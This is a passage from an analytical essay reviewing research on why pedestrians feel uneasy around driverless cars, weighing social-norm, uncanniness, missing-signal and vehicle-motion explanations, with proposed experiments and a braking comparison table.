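The travellers stared, and some were amused. Brown and colleagues think such encounters add up to a lot of small frustrations, but they didn't measure frustration, and they chose clips that showed the difficulties clearly. Cleaning robots are also much cruder than robotaxis, and the researchers say it would be unfair to grade the robots on social skills. The study is convincing evidence that people expect mutual adjustment, but much weaker evidence of how unpleasant they find its absence.

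In the golf cart survey, people who imagined being the pedestrian mostly wanted to clear the way, while those who imagined riding in the cart mostly wanted it to stay behind, and 11 of the riders said it shouldn't rely on people moving. Each side wanted to defer to the other, but having the cart stay behind them made some of the pedestrians anxious. Participants rated the cart as less safe when it asked a group to let it through than when it followed them.

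At a road crossing, a driverless car may well do all the adjusting. An article in Scientific American compares a crosswalk to a game of chicken whose outcome depends on the local norm about who waits, and argues that the game changes when a car always acts predictably. If pedestrians know that the car will stop, they can walk. Someone who cares about mutual adjustment should find this slightly awkward too, as when a person holds a door for too long. If pedestrians are delighted instead, they probably dislike having to give way, and the norm is more self-interested than it seems.

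### Being answerable

Garfinkel used "accountable" in two connected senses. People act in ways that others can make sense of, and others can ask them to explain themselves when they don't. The robot in the airport hall was accountable in neither sense, because nobody could see why it had stopped or ask it to explain.

Suppose a car stops halfway across a zebra crossing and a pedestrian has to walk round its bonnet. If the car has a driver, she can glare and the driver can raise a hand in apology, which settles the matter within seconds. A robotaxi has no driver to see her glare or look embarrassed, and the company can only answer a complaint later.

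People sometimes hold robots to account. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a window cleaner who stopped work and stood aside for a delivery robot. A person given way like this would probably have hurried past, but the robot seemed to slow down. The window cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. In context, the kick looks more like hurrying along a dawdling friend than like vandalism. However, the window cleaner may have been talking partly to the researcher with the camera, and presumably didn't expect the robot to explain itself.

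If pedestrians miss having somebody to hold to account, a robotaxi's odd behaviour should prompt them to look for a substitute, perhaps the passenger in the back, a bystander or the phone number on the door. An explanation should also calm them, even if it comes too late to be useful. If they just walk on, as the travellers in the airport usually did, answerability probably matters less than sociologists think.

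### Having somebody in charge

The last norm that a driverless car may violate is the expectation that a responsible person is in control of a dangerous machine. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries but not the United States have signed, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy this rule if it complies with national law. Pedestrians may still expect a human driver, however. In the focus groups described in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, people said that they consider a driver's behaviour and characteristics, as well as any communication, when they cross.

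A driverless car is comparable to a crane swinging a load over the pavement with nobody in the cab. Passers-by don't need a crane operator to nod at them, but many would be alarmed to see the cab empty. Even if the crane had an excellent safety record, they would be alarmed because they take it for granted that somebody ought to be up there.

This norm differs from the others because people who object to the crane's empty cab are objecting to whoever left it empty. The crane itself doesn't have to seem like someone. If the same is true of driverless cars, a pedestrian can feel that something is wrong without sensing any social presence. The argument would still be about norms, but it would no longer start from social presence.

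An experiment could test whether pedestrians are uneasy because nobody is in charge of the car. An attentive supervisor would sit in the passenger seat but never look at pedestrians, so someone would be in charge but pedestrians would still get no acknowledgement. If pedestrians relaxed, the lack of a responsible person had made them uneasy, and if they didn't, their unease must have another cause.

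### The missing test

Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument directly, either on the street or by asking people to picture a crossing. A test would need to compare equally safe crossings with and without a driver, measuring how strongly people sense the car as a social presence, whether they think it has broken a norm, and how uneasy they feel. It would then check whether perceived norm violations explain the difference in unease. The Korean experiment's interviews covered unease, but it didn't measure norms. The golf cart survey covered norms and perceived safety but had no driver for comparison, and the two video studies didn't measure feelings.

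The closest to a suitable study design comes from robotics. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues treat keeping social norms, seeming safe and being easy to read as three separate principles. They programmed a robot to pass people in ways that combined these principles differently, and asked people online to rank the videos. Researchers could do the same with a car by having it keep or break a norm while its speed and distance stay the same. But a ranking shows only which behaviour people prefer, and someone may prefer a robot that keeps a norm without being uneasy about one that breaks it.

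### Can a car be rude?

One objection is that norms apply only to beings that can follow them. Nobody thinks a falling branch is inconsiderate. A robotaxi can't understand thanks, so on this view it breaks no norm by not giving them, and a pedestrian who feels snubbed is making a mistake she would correct if she thought about it for a moment. People who jump in front of robotaxis seem to agree, since they evidently don't think they owe the car any consideration.

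The objection is right about blame but doesn't settle what people feel. Brown and colleagues argue that people will understand a robot's movements socially however incompetent the robot is, and the mother in the airport could feel that the robot had cut her off without any theory of robot minds. Somebody who can follow norms is also usually responsible for the machine. If a dog jumps up at a stranger, the stranger looks at the owner. A robotaxi also has an owner, but the owner isn't present.

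People may forgive machines more readily than they forgive each other. If they do, a driverless car that breaks a norm should cause less unease than a driver who breaks the same norm.

There is some evidence against this. In the Swedish picture study, people rated a car's bad behaviour as more intentional when nobody was driving it. Connecticut Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* (2024) quotes a passenger who faulted a robotaxi for something he does all the time: "Because the robot should be perfect, right?" In the same piece, Nidhi Kalra of the think tank RAND says the companies themselves have raised expectations so high. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) criticises society at large for the same double standard.

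However, these examples are mostly about mistakes and crashes. People may well demand flawless driving from a machine without caring whether it thanks them. They are probably most forgiving about manners, where little is at stake, so this objection is still fairly strong against the norms of acknowledgement and thanks. It is much weaker against the expectation that somebody should be in charge.

### Drivers behind dark glass

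The hardest case for the argument is an ordinary car whose driver pedestrians can't see, as often happens because of tinted glass, glare or darkness. The driver can't visibly acknowledge pedestrians and can watch them without being watched back. Yet people cross in front of these cars all the time, and few would call them eerie.

One reply is that dark glass does bother people, but they encounter it less often than one might think. British law requires the windscreen of most cars to let through at least 75% of the light and the front side windows at least 70%. But the law doesn't prevent glare or darkness, and pedestrians cope with both.

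A better reply is that a pedestrian who can't see the driver still knows that there is one. She can suppose that he has looked at her, and he can flash his headlights or wind down the window. This seems right, but it has a cost. It implies that she doesn't need to receive the acknowledgement as long as she can imagine someone giving it. And it leaves the hidden driver breaking only some of the norms that a driverless car may break:

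| Norm | Driver hidden by dark glass | Car with nobody driving |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging people | Appears to break it | Breaks it |
| Not watching unseen | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Giving thanks | Can still flash the lights | Breaks it, unless programmed to signal thanks |
| Adjusting to each other | Keeps it | Depends on the software |
| Being answerable | Can still get out and explain | Breaks it on the spot |
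| Having somebody in charge | Keeps it | Breaks it, unless a distant company counts |

If pedestrians are at ease with hidden drivers, the first two norms in the table explain little of why driverless cars unsettle them. Answerability and having somebody in charge seem more likely explanations, and neither depends much on glances. Researchers could test this by driving a car with blacked-out windows past two groups of pedestrians and telling only one group that nobody is inside. Both groups would see the same car and the same driving, and neither would get a nod, so any extra unease in the group that believed the car was empty would have to come from that belief.

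## The view that the unease is uncanniness or creepiness

Even if pedestrians were more uneasy about a blacked-out car when they believed it was empty, that wouldn't show that the car had broken a norm. They might simply find it eerie, as they would a rocking chair that started rocking by itself. On this view, the unease comes from ambiguity about either what sort of thing the car is or whether it is a threat, and these two kinds of ambiguity lead to different predictions.

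### A valley with no place for cars

The best-known theory of eerie machines comes from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. Ernst Jentsch had made the underlying observation 64 years earlier, writing that machines that blow trumpets or dance "very easily give one a feeling of unease" (quoted in The Psychologist). In the authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), Mori argues that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, until the likeness is close but imperfect. People then find the robots eerie, and warm to them again only as the likeness becomes complete. His example is a prosthetic hand that looks real but feels cold and limp when shaken. Mori offered no data, but *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of 72 later experiments that found a large effect.

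A driverless car is a poor candidate for the uncanny valley. Mori put industrial robots near the zero point of his graph because they have no faces or legs and people feel hardly any affinity for them. He added in a note that even these robots look more human than most machinery because they have arms, which a car doesn't. Mori also thought that movement made eerie things eerier, but that an industrial robot became slightly more likeable if its gripper moved like a human hand. His theory therefore suggests that a steering wheel that turns as if somebody were holding it should make people like the car a little more.

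Newer versions of the theory depend less on looks. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, showed in simulations that affinity can also fall when something's appearance doesn't match its motion. An empty seat behind a turning wheel might count as such a mismatch, although their experiment used pictures that blended robots with humans. When they blurred the pictures, affinity for the half-human ones dipped less. If cars work the same way, an empty seat in plain view should be eerier than one behind glare, which would fit how calmly people cross in front of dark windscreens.

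### The wheel that turns by itself

In an NPR story republished by Connecticut Public, the New Yorker cartoonist Amy Kurzweil, who had taken a couple of Waymo rides in San Francisco, said that seeing the steering wheel spin with nobody behind it triggers "our nightmare sense that there should be somebody there, and there isn't". She was a passenger, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car can see the same wheel through the windscreen.

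One explanation is that the wheel suggests a mind where there shouldn't be one. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) argue that human-like robots are unnerving because people see minds in them, and that the unease comes from perceived experience (the capacity to feel) rather than perceived agency (the capacity to plan and act). In their first experiment, 120 people watched 12 seconds of a robot called Kaspar, either from the front, with its face visible, or from behind, with only wiring and components visible. People who saw the face were more unnerved (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale). They also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

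Their second experiment is more relevant to cars because it removed the human appearance. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer. Some read only that it was very powerful, some that it could plan ahead and act with self-control, and some that it felt hunger, fear and other emotions. The computer that could feel scored 3.27 for unease. The one that could plan scored 1.36, hardly different from the 1.22 for the one described only as powerful.

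This does little to explain why a steering wheel that turns by itself is unsettling. The wheel suggests that something is steering, which is agency, but not that anything is in pain. Gray and Wegner say that people may call a car upset without meaning it, and that a car that really was upset would be unnerving. But few pedestrians can suspect that a robotaxi is upset.

In online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), people read descriptions of new robots. They found robots that could feel the eeriest, but they also found robots that could plan and control themselves eerier than robots that were mere tools. Agency alone may therefore be enough to make a driverless car seem mildly eerie. This doesn't quite agree with the earlier result, and neither study involved a machine that could hit a pedestrian.

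The wheel may also be uncanny without suggesting a mind. In *Experiences of the uncanny reveal cracks in our metaphysics*, the philosopher Mark Windsor argues that the feeling arises when experience contradicts a deep and often unconscious belief about the world. People who grew up with ordinary cars believe, probably without having put it into words, that a steering wheel turns because somebody turns it. Watching one turn by itself contradicts that belief. This explanation seems closer to what Kurzweil described, which was more an absence than a presence, and it doesn't depend on a broken norm or a suspicion that the car can think.

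### Not knowing whether to be afraid

A person can also know what the car is without knowing whether it is dangerous. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, treat this sort of doubt as the essence of being creeped out. A mugger with a gun is terrifying but not creepy, because the victim knows what the threat is. Someone who hears a noise in a dark alley doesn't know, and mistaking an attacker for a cat would be worse than mistaking a cat for an attacker. They suggest that creepiness evolved to keep people watchful while the doubt lasts. The feeling is unpleasant partly because it leaves people stuck, since running away from an odd stranger would be embarrassing and staying might be dangerous.

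In an online survey, 1,341 people imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy" and rated how likely that person was to have each of 44 characteristics. On a scale of 1 to 5, having watched the friend before interacting got the highest rating (4.55), and never looking the friend in the eye got 3.74. In another part of the survey, participants strongly agreed that creepy people made them uncomfortable because they couldn't predict what those people would do (4.33).

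A robotaxi fits this list fairly well, since it watches people and never meets their eye. But both behaviours also breach civil inattention, so the norm-violation view can explain the unease too. The two views differ on why the behaviours matter. On McAndrew and Koehnke's account, odd behaviour is creepy because it might be a sign of danger, and it should stop being creepy once the observer is sure there is none.

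The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it recorded what people think creepy strangers are like rather than how they react to meeting one. McAndrew and Koehnke also cite an item about understanding a creepy person's intentions as support, but its average was 2.96, almost exactly neutral, so it is very weak support.

Their account predicts that a robotaxi driving towards a pedestrian at 50 km/h should be frightening rather than creepy, because the danger is obvious. A car should seem creepy when it has nearly stopped a few metres from the crossing and may or may not be about to move.

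Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2024), in *What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?*, points out that plenty of uncertain threats aren't creepy, such as a footbridge that may be unsafe or an aggressive dog that may be able to jump its fence. He and the horror scholar Mathias Clasen think creepiness also requires trouble reading another mind, which makes its owner seem threateningly unpredictable. A pedestrian may worry about a lorry parked on a hill with a doubtful handbrake without wondering what it intends, but she may well wonder this about a robotaxi that edges forward while she is deciding whether to cross.

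This is probably the best version of the creepiness view for cars. It explains why slow, hesitant movement would bother pedestrians, and why a hidden human driver doesn't, because a pedestrian who can't see the driver's face still knows roughly how drivers think. Like the social explanation, it assumes that the pedestrian perceives some agency in the car, since she couldn't otherwise have trouble reading it, but it doesn't require her to expect manners from it.

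### Does anything creepy have to break a norm?

The philosophers Fischer and Fredericks (2020) argue in *The Creeps as a Moral Emotion* that what people do is creepy when it is insensitive to basic moral norms, reasons or values. In one example, a stranger on an empty subway car sits down pressed against you, and when you ask him to move, he grins and asks whether he is making you uncomfortable. In another version, the stranger is alarmed at the request, explains that travellers in her small town keep each other company, apologises and changes seats. Both strangers broke the same social norm, but Fischer and Fredericks argue that only the first is creepy, because only he is indifferent to causing needless discomfort.

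Fischer and Fredericks's account connects creepiness to a breach, as the norm-violation view does, but it gives that view little support because most of the norms that a driverless car might break are too minor to count. They say that harmless violations of social norms aren't creepy, and they tentatively count gratitude among the less basic moral considerations. So even a human driver who never waved in thanks wouldn't be creepy on their account. They also exclude anything incapable of moral judgement, which they suggest may rule out crocodiles and would presumably rule out robotaxis.

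Fischer and Fredericks do allow that objects can be creepy in a different, non-moral way, like a statue so lifelike that a visitor suspects it is a person. The visitor is disturbed because she doubts whether the statue is an agent at all. The same doubt might well arise about a car, but then the explanation is ambiguity again. The moral sense of creepiness could apply to the company. If a pedestrian thought Waymo knew that its cars frightened people and didn't care, she could find that creepy in exactly this moral sense.

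In their reply, *Creeped Out*, Bernstein and Nolan offer counterexamples to the link between creepiness and moral insensitivity. A dry cleaner who cheats on his taxes without a second thought and an armed robber who points a shotgun at bank customers are both morally insensitive, but neither is creepy. Bernstein and Nolan also imagine a friend who has one plastic surgery after another until you realize she is turning herself into Marilyn Monroe. This is creepy, even though she wrongs nobody.

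The robber and tax cheat examples are convincing. The Monroe case is a good objection to Fischer and Fredericks but weaker support for the ambiguity view, because Bernstein and Nolan concede that the friend is probably flouting social norms, if not moral ones. Someone who thinks creepiness comes from broken social norms could accept the case. Bernstein and Nolan's spider example is harder for that person to explain. They think people react to baby spiders hatching in the same general way as to creepy human behaviour, and spiders have no norms to break. Fischer and Fredericks could answer that they were writing only about people, but then their account wouldn't cover driverless cars either.

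In place of the moral account, Bernstein and Nolan propose that creepy things share a tendency to creep out suitable observers in suitable circumstances, much as funny things tend to amuse people with a good sense of humour. Creepy things typically involve some indirect threat and some unpredictability, they say, but neither is required. People can reasonably differ, so a pedestrian who shudders at a robotaxi and one who feels nothing needn't disagree about any fact. The account competes with the norm-violation view because it allows a car to be creepy whether or not it has broken a norm. By itself it predicts very little, because it doesn't specify which features of the car cause the unease.

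Design researchers have stayed closer to explanations based on norms. *Exploring Creepy Futures* (Ramirez Gomez and Stawarz, 2025), a paper on imagined gadgets that are creepy on purpose, cites a definition that calls technology creepy when its data collection or human-like features clash with "social norms and expectations". The word "expectations" blurs the dispute over norms, because a steering wheel that turns by itself clashes with what people expect, but nobody would blame it for doing so.

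### Accepting a car that gives you the creeps

Gambino and Sundar (2019), in *Acceptance of self-driving cars*, surveyed 404 people to examine whether the cars' superhuman abilities make them more eerie or more desirable. The strongest predictor of acceptance was belief in "posthuman ability", the idea that machines can outperform humans. It had about twice the effect of other significant beliefs, such as the idea that the cars are cool, according to WardsAuto's *Leap of Faith Needed for AVs to Move Ahead*. People who thought the cars were dangerous or creepy were significantly less likely to accept them.

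This is some evidence against the idea that people recoil from machines because they are too capable. It fits Gray and Wegner's suggestion that people are happy for robots to do things, as long as the robots don't feel things. But it can't show what a pedestrian feels at the kerb. Acceptance is a judgement about whether the cars should be on the road, and people often accept things they find creepy, such as a graveyard in their town. A respondent could believe that the car drives better than any human, rate it fully acceptable, and still find the empty driver's seat unsettling. The survey also shows only which beliefs went with acceptance.

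Nobody seems to have measured how eerie pedestrians find a driverless car as they cross in front of it. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), in which cyclists encountered an automated vehicle several times, sometimes with no driver in it. When the researchers asked whether anything had stood out, a few cyclists mentioned the missing driver and said it had made them curious, confused or more cautious. Many had noticed nothing unusual. This is some evidence against the view that an empty driver's seat is viscerally disturbing, although a cyclist watching the road may not look into the car for long, and the question wasn't about eeriness.

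### Taking out the wheel and the seat

Kurzweil thought that a car with no steering wheel or driver's seat would be less uncanny. Waymo's head of design told NPR in 2024 that the company would like to remove both, though American rules still required them at the time. Amazon's Zoox already runs robotaxis with neither, but comparing them with Waymo's on the street would prove little, because the two companies' cars also look and drive differently. A better test would be to film one car at a crossing and edit the wheel and seat out of half the copies.

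If the eeriness comes from seeing that somebody is missing, it should drop sharply in the edited film, because nothing in the car would suggest that anybody ought to be there. If pedestrians are uneasy because the car might be about to move, the edit shouldn't reduce their unease and could even increase it, since a turning wheel shows which way the car is about to go. On the norm-violation view, the unease should also remain, because the car still acknowledges nobody and has nobody in charge. However, the wheel and seat may be part of what makes the car feel like a social presence, and people might expect less of it without them, so researchers would also have to measure social presence. If unease fell while social presence stayed the same, that would count against the norm-violation view.

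A robotaxi that thanked pedestrians in a warm, sincere-sounding voice would test whether the unease comes from a lack of courtesy or from the car seeming to have a mind. The voice should make anyone who had missed being thanked feel better, but if Gray and Wegner are right, it should make people feel worse, because the car would now seem to have feelings. The psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley found a hint in favour of the voice. Making a self-driving car seem more human could increase trust, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*. But they studied people inside the car, who may want company more than pedestrians do.

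The simplest test would be to put a car on a stand in a showroom, with its wheels off the ground, and let the steering wheel turn by itself. The car couldn't hit anybody, would have no reason to signal to anybody, and wouldn't need anybody in charge. If visitors still found it creepy, neither danger nor a breach of social norms could be the cause.

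## The view that pedestrians miss the driver's signals

On this view, driverless cars make pedestrians uneasy because information is missing. A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know what a car will do next, and drivers have always helped her predict this, which an empty seat can't do. The problem doesn't arise with a car on a showroom stand, because nobody needs to predict its movements. Nor does she have to find the car eerie or rude to feel uneasy. People get restless on a railway platform when the departure board goes blank, even though they don't expect social behaviour from the board.

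### Seeing her and waiting for her

When a driver looks at a pedestrian and then nods her across, the look shows awareness ("I have seen you") and the nod shows intent ("I will wait"). Either can occur without the other. A driver who has priority may look straight at her and drive on. Another may stop to read a house number without noticing her, then pull away as she steps in front of the car.

A pedestrian who knows that a car is waiting for her also knows that it has detected her, but a car that has detected her may still go first. The car's movement can also mislead her about its intent. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* gives the example of an automated vehicle that slows down before turning at a junction, while a pedestrian nearby thinks it is slowing down for her. Seeing a driver's face might have corrected her mistake.

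Some early evidence fits this view well. In an experiment by Lagström and Lundgren, described by Rasouli and Tsotsos, a hidden person drove while a dummy driver behaved in various ways. Every pedestrian crossed when the dummy driver made eye contact, but 20% didn't when he was on the phone, and 60% didn't when he was reading a newspaper or wasn't there at all. This view would explain why the last two results were the same, since a driver reading a newspaper gives pedestrians no more information than an empty seat. If they were mainly put off by eeriness, the empty seat should have stopped more of them from crossing.

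### The parking garage in Gothenburg

Azra Habibovic and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several vehicle companies, used the same kind of car for both experiments in *Communicating Intent*. The person in the usual driving seat either seemed to drive and sought eye contact, or read a newspaper while the car seemed to drive itself. A metre-long strip of lights along the top of the windscreen could show that the car was in automated mode, about to yield, waiting or about to set off.

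In the first experiment, nine people, mostly students, stood at the kerb of a dead-end street and imagined they were at a zebra crossing. The car approached at about 12 km/h, started braking 20 metres away and stopped about 5 metres short of them. They didn't cross, but said whether they would have set off before it stopped. One of the nine would have set off without the lights, and three with them. Participants also reported feeling calmer and more in control with the lights on. The experiment included no ordinary car for comparison, so participants who said they missed being acknowledged were comparing these encounters with their everyday crossings.

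The second experiment did include an ordinary car. Twenty-four people walked out from behind a wall in a parking garage, crossed to a parking meter as if to pay for a ticket, and walked back. The researchers had dropped the "waiting" signal, which had confused people. After nine practice encounters, in which they learned what the lights meant, participants met the car eight more times in random order and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When the car was approaching, the median rating was 5 for the ordinary car, 3 for the automated car without lights and 5 for the automated car with lights. When it was standing still, the medians were 5, 4 and 5. When it drove past before they reached the roadway, the differences weren't significant.

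This is what the information view predicts. People felt less safe when the car's next move mattered and they couldn't tell what it would be, and the lights removed the difference. Some of their complaints were about awareness ("I did not know if it has noticed me at all") and others about intent ("I could not figure out if it would accelerate or not"). One participant inferred intent from awareness, saying of the ordinary car, "driver looked at me, she was not going to accelerate". None of the lights was meant to show awareness alone, yet one participant said they "showed clearly it has noticed me". This was a natural way to read the yielding signal, because it came on as the pedestrian appeared round the corner.

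The participants were surprised at how much they relied on drivers. This supports the information view if they judged their reliance correctly, but people who have just discovered a habit may exaggerate it.

The experiments have weaknesses too. Pedestrians saw a man reading a newspaper at the wheel rather than an empty seat, and they may have reacted to his carelessness. The researchers also explained the lights to participants beforehand, so participants could probably guess that the lights were meant to help. And a safety rating combines fear with uncertainty and doesn't measure eeriness or affront, so the lights may not have changed those feelings.

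### Ninety per cent and ninety-six per cent

If pedestrians miss drivers' signals, drivers must have been giving them fairly often. Researchers cite two figures that seem to conflict: pedestrians and drivers communicate without words in about 90% of encounters, and 96% of pedestrians make no explicit gesture to drivers.

*Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) reports that pedestrians looked or glanced towards the approaching traffic before crossing in more than 90% of cases. The researchers coded 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour in 346 short clips, taken from about 240 hours of driving. Of these clips, 276 came from the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk. The researchers count looking as communication because it can show the driver that someone wants to cross. But their cameras faced the street and didn't record the driver's eyes or hands, so the figure doesn't distinguish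 pedestrians who made eye contact with the driver from those who were only checking for a gap.

Later work has overstated this finding. Furuya, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Embodiment for Pedestrian Interactions in Crossing Scenarios*, cite Rasouli and colleagues as finding non-verbal communication "between the pedestrian and the driver" in 90% of situations, which suggests that the driver took part.

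In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) coded videos of busy traffic and concluded that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent". *Using an automated vehicle’s lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) reports their counts at a crosswalk, where 96% of pedestrians made no explicit gesture to drivers and no driver made one to a pedestrian.

One study counted looks and the other counted gestures, so a pedestrian who looks at the car without gesturing belongs to both the 90% and the 96%. The two studies nearly agree on gestures, which Rasouli and colleagues also counted. They found 13 hand gestures and 11 nods, or just under 4% of their 654 samples, although some samples show only part of a crossing. Their conclusion puts gestures and nods at 15% of cases, but this matches their share of the 162 recorded responses, which also include stopping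 and speeding up.

The two studies disagree about what the looks mean. According to Rasouli and Tsotsos, Dey and Terken argue that pedestrians watch the car and don't care about the state of the driver. Rasouli and Tsotsos find this questionable, partly because Dey and Terken admitted that they couldn't track anyone's gaze accurately. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to *Agreeing To Cross*. Neither study shows how often drivers looked back, which is the number that matters most for the information view. They do show that waves and nods are too rare for pedestrians to miss them much, so if pedestrians miss a signal from the driver, it is probably the driver's gaze.

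### What pedestrians can see through a windscreen

The woman in the opening example looked for the driver of a car that was fifty metres away when she reached the kerb. She very probably couldn't have seen a driver at that distance.

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, photographed a parked saloon car in nine lighting conditions, including glare, tree shadow and night, from distances of 5 to 30 metres. They showed the pictures online to two groups of 180 people. One group had to say whether there was a driver, and answered "I can't see" 71% of the time. The other had to say where the driver was looking, and gave that answer 87% of the time. Even at 5 metres, about 60% of the second group's answers were "I can't see", rising to 91% at 15 metres. When people did give an answer about gaze, they were right only 60% of the time, not much better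 than a coin toss.

Before looking at a dozen photographs, 66% of participants said that they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross, and 79% believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do it. Afterwards, only 53% still believed that pedestrians can see well enough.

AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians usually decide from the car's movement alone. At 20 mph, a car 30 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds. Pedestrians want more time than that to cross, so they must have decided before they could see the driver. The argument is convincing for a car that keeps its speed, but a pedestrian who waits while a car slows down and comes close has time to look inside. Habibovic and colleagues cite evidence that pedestrians rely on eye contact at low speeds and on the vehicle's behaviour at higher ones, and the car in their own study never went faster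 than a slow cyclist.

People may also see better on a real street than in a still photograph on a screen. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* reports that 37 cyclists were right 93% of the time when asked to check for a driver in a car approaching at about 10 km/h. Without that instruction, only 30% mentioned that the driver had sometimes been missing. The paper also describes an experiment by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of people correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognised a driver who was there, presumably because of glare.

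Poor visibility is a problem for the other explanations too. If a pedestrian can't see into the car, the empty seat can hardly unsettle her until the car is close, unless she already knows from the sensors on the roof that it is a robotaxi.

### Reassurance without information

Many pedestrians say they rely on drivers' eyes, which is odd if they so rarely see them. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that people explain their decisions incorrectly afterwards. A pedestrian looks towards the windscreen, the car slows down, and she concludes that the driver saw her looking. Looking would then have reassured her, but she would already have learned what she needed to know from the car's braking.

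Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, found that people were more likely to feel safe crossing in front of a car if its driver had looked at them. In the study, 1,835 people watched animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. If the driver turned to look at them when the car began to brake, 50% were holding the key by the time it stopped. If the driver hadn't looked yet, 31% were.

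The timing of the driver's look also mattered. People felt safer when the driver started looking at them as the car braked than when he had been looking since the car came into view. If he looked away once the car had stopped, they felt less safe than if he had never looked. They seem to have taken the change as a clue to what he would do next, since a longer look should have been at least as reassuring if looks were merely comforting. But they may also have found a turning head easier to notice. The car's movement mattered more than the look, which had little effect when the car didn't slow down. People let go of the key when the car set off again, whoever was looking at them.

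The experiment probably overstates the value of eye contact on the street. The videos zoomed in on the car, participants knew that the study was about eye contact, and the researchers asked about it after every video. The car also stopped in 10 of the 11 videos with eye contact but in only one of the two without, so participants could have learned from the videos to expect the car to stop when the driver made eye contact.

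Furuya and colleagues had 26 people in virtual reality headsets cross in front of an automated car with an empty driver's seat, a virtual driver staring straight ahead or a virtual driver who turned to look at them. The car stopped half the time in all three conditions, so the driver's look didn't help people predict whether it would stop. Even so, 25 of the 26 preferred the driver who looked at them, and 18 talked about being seen or acknowledged, or about the car being aware of them. But they didn't feel significantly safer with that driver. When the car stopped, they rated their safety at 5.81 out of 7 with the driver who looked at them and 5.87 with the empty seat, and they took equally long to decide.

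This is good evidence that people value a look even when it gives them no information about intent. They may still have valued it as information about awareness, or just liked it, since they were in no physical danger in virtual reality. Fifteen participants liked the staring driver least, and 11 liked the empty seat least. If being ignored by a person is worse than seeing an empty seat, the newspaper reader in the garage may have made the automated car seem less safe than an empty one would have.

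### Dark glass and an "I see you" light

If driverless cars unsettle pedestrians because they miss the driver's signals, dark windows that hide a driver should bother them about as much as an empty seat. There is some evidence that dark windows do bother them. Yang, whose work Rasouli and Tsotsos describe, found that people felt most uncomfortable when dark windows hid the driver. In an experiment by Faas, Stange and Baumann, which Onkhar and colleagues summarise, 65 pedestrians felt safer with a driver who made eye contact than with blacked-out windows, although they started walking no sooner. However, both studies concerned cars that supposedly drove themselves, and dark windows may bother people less when they assume someone is driving.

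A light that shows when a car will stop tells a pedestrian what the car is going to do. The information view and the norm view also differ over a second light, one that shows awareness by coming on whenever the car has detected her and is never wrong. With both lights she would have all the information she needs. On the norm view she might still be uneasy, because the second light may seem to her no more an acknowledgement than an automatic tap turning on when she holds out her hands. But she might also accept it as a sort of glance. One participant in the garage said that the lights were "almost like having eye contact with the driver".

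Researchers could test the two views against each other by moving the awareness light. It would be on the bonnet in half the crossings and on a roadside post in the other half, placed so that the pedestrian could watch it and the car together. She would get the same information either way, so the information view predicts that she would feel equally at ease with both. If she wants the car itself to acknowledge her, she should feel more at ease when the light is on the bonnet.

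## The view that the unease comes from how the car moves

A pedestrian who can tell from a car's movement that it will wait doesn't need a signal light or a nod from a driver. Researchers use the term implicit communication for what people can learn from a car's speed, braking, distance and position. If pedestrians rely on these cues as heavily as they seem to, the absence of a driver may hardly matter. Driverless cars would then unsettle people only when their movements were hard to interpret, and one that moved like a well-driven ordinary car would bother almost nobody.

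### Braking early and braking late

A car that holds its speed close to a crossing probably isn't going to stop. The first sign that it will stop is the start of braking. Cars also slow down for bends, bumps and parking spaces, but if one starts to slow just after a pedestrian reaches the kerb, she has some reason to think it is slowing for her. A driver who then stops well back leaves her room, while one who stops with the bumper almost in her path seems impatient to go. A car that keeps creeping forward may be about to go.

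Suppose the woman at the kerb again sees a car fifty metres from her path, doing 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), but this time it will stop five metres short of it. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d, and it takes 2d/v seconds. The car has 45 metres to stop in if it starts braking at once, but only 15 if it keeps its speed for another 30 metres.

| | Early and gentle | Late and hard |
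|---|---|---|
| Starts braking | 50 m from her path | 20 m from her path |
| Deceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| Speed after 2.7 seconds | 27 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance from her path after 2.7 seconds | 25 m | 20 m |
| Comes to a stop | After 8.1 seconds | After 5.4 seconds |

The car that brakes late stops 2.7 seconds sooner than the one that brakes early, because it spends longer at full speed. If the pedestrian always waits for a complete stop, this saves her time. But for the first 2.7 seconds the car moves exactly like one that isn't going to stop, and when it starts to brake, it would reach her in only 1.8 seconds at its current speed.

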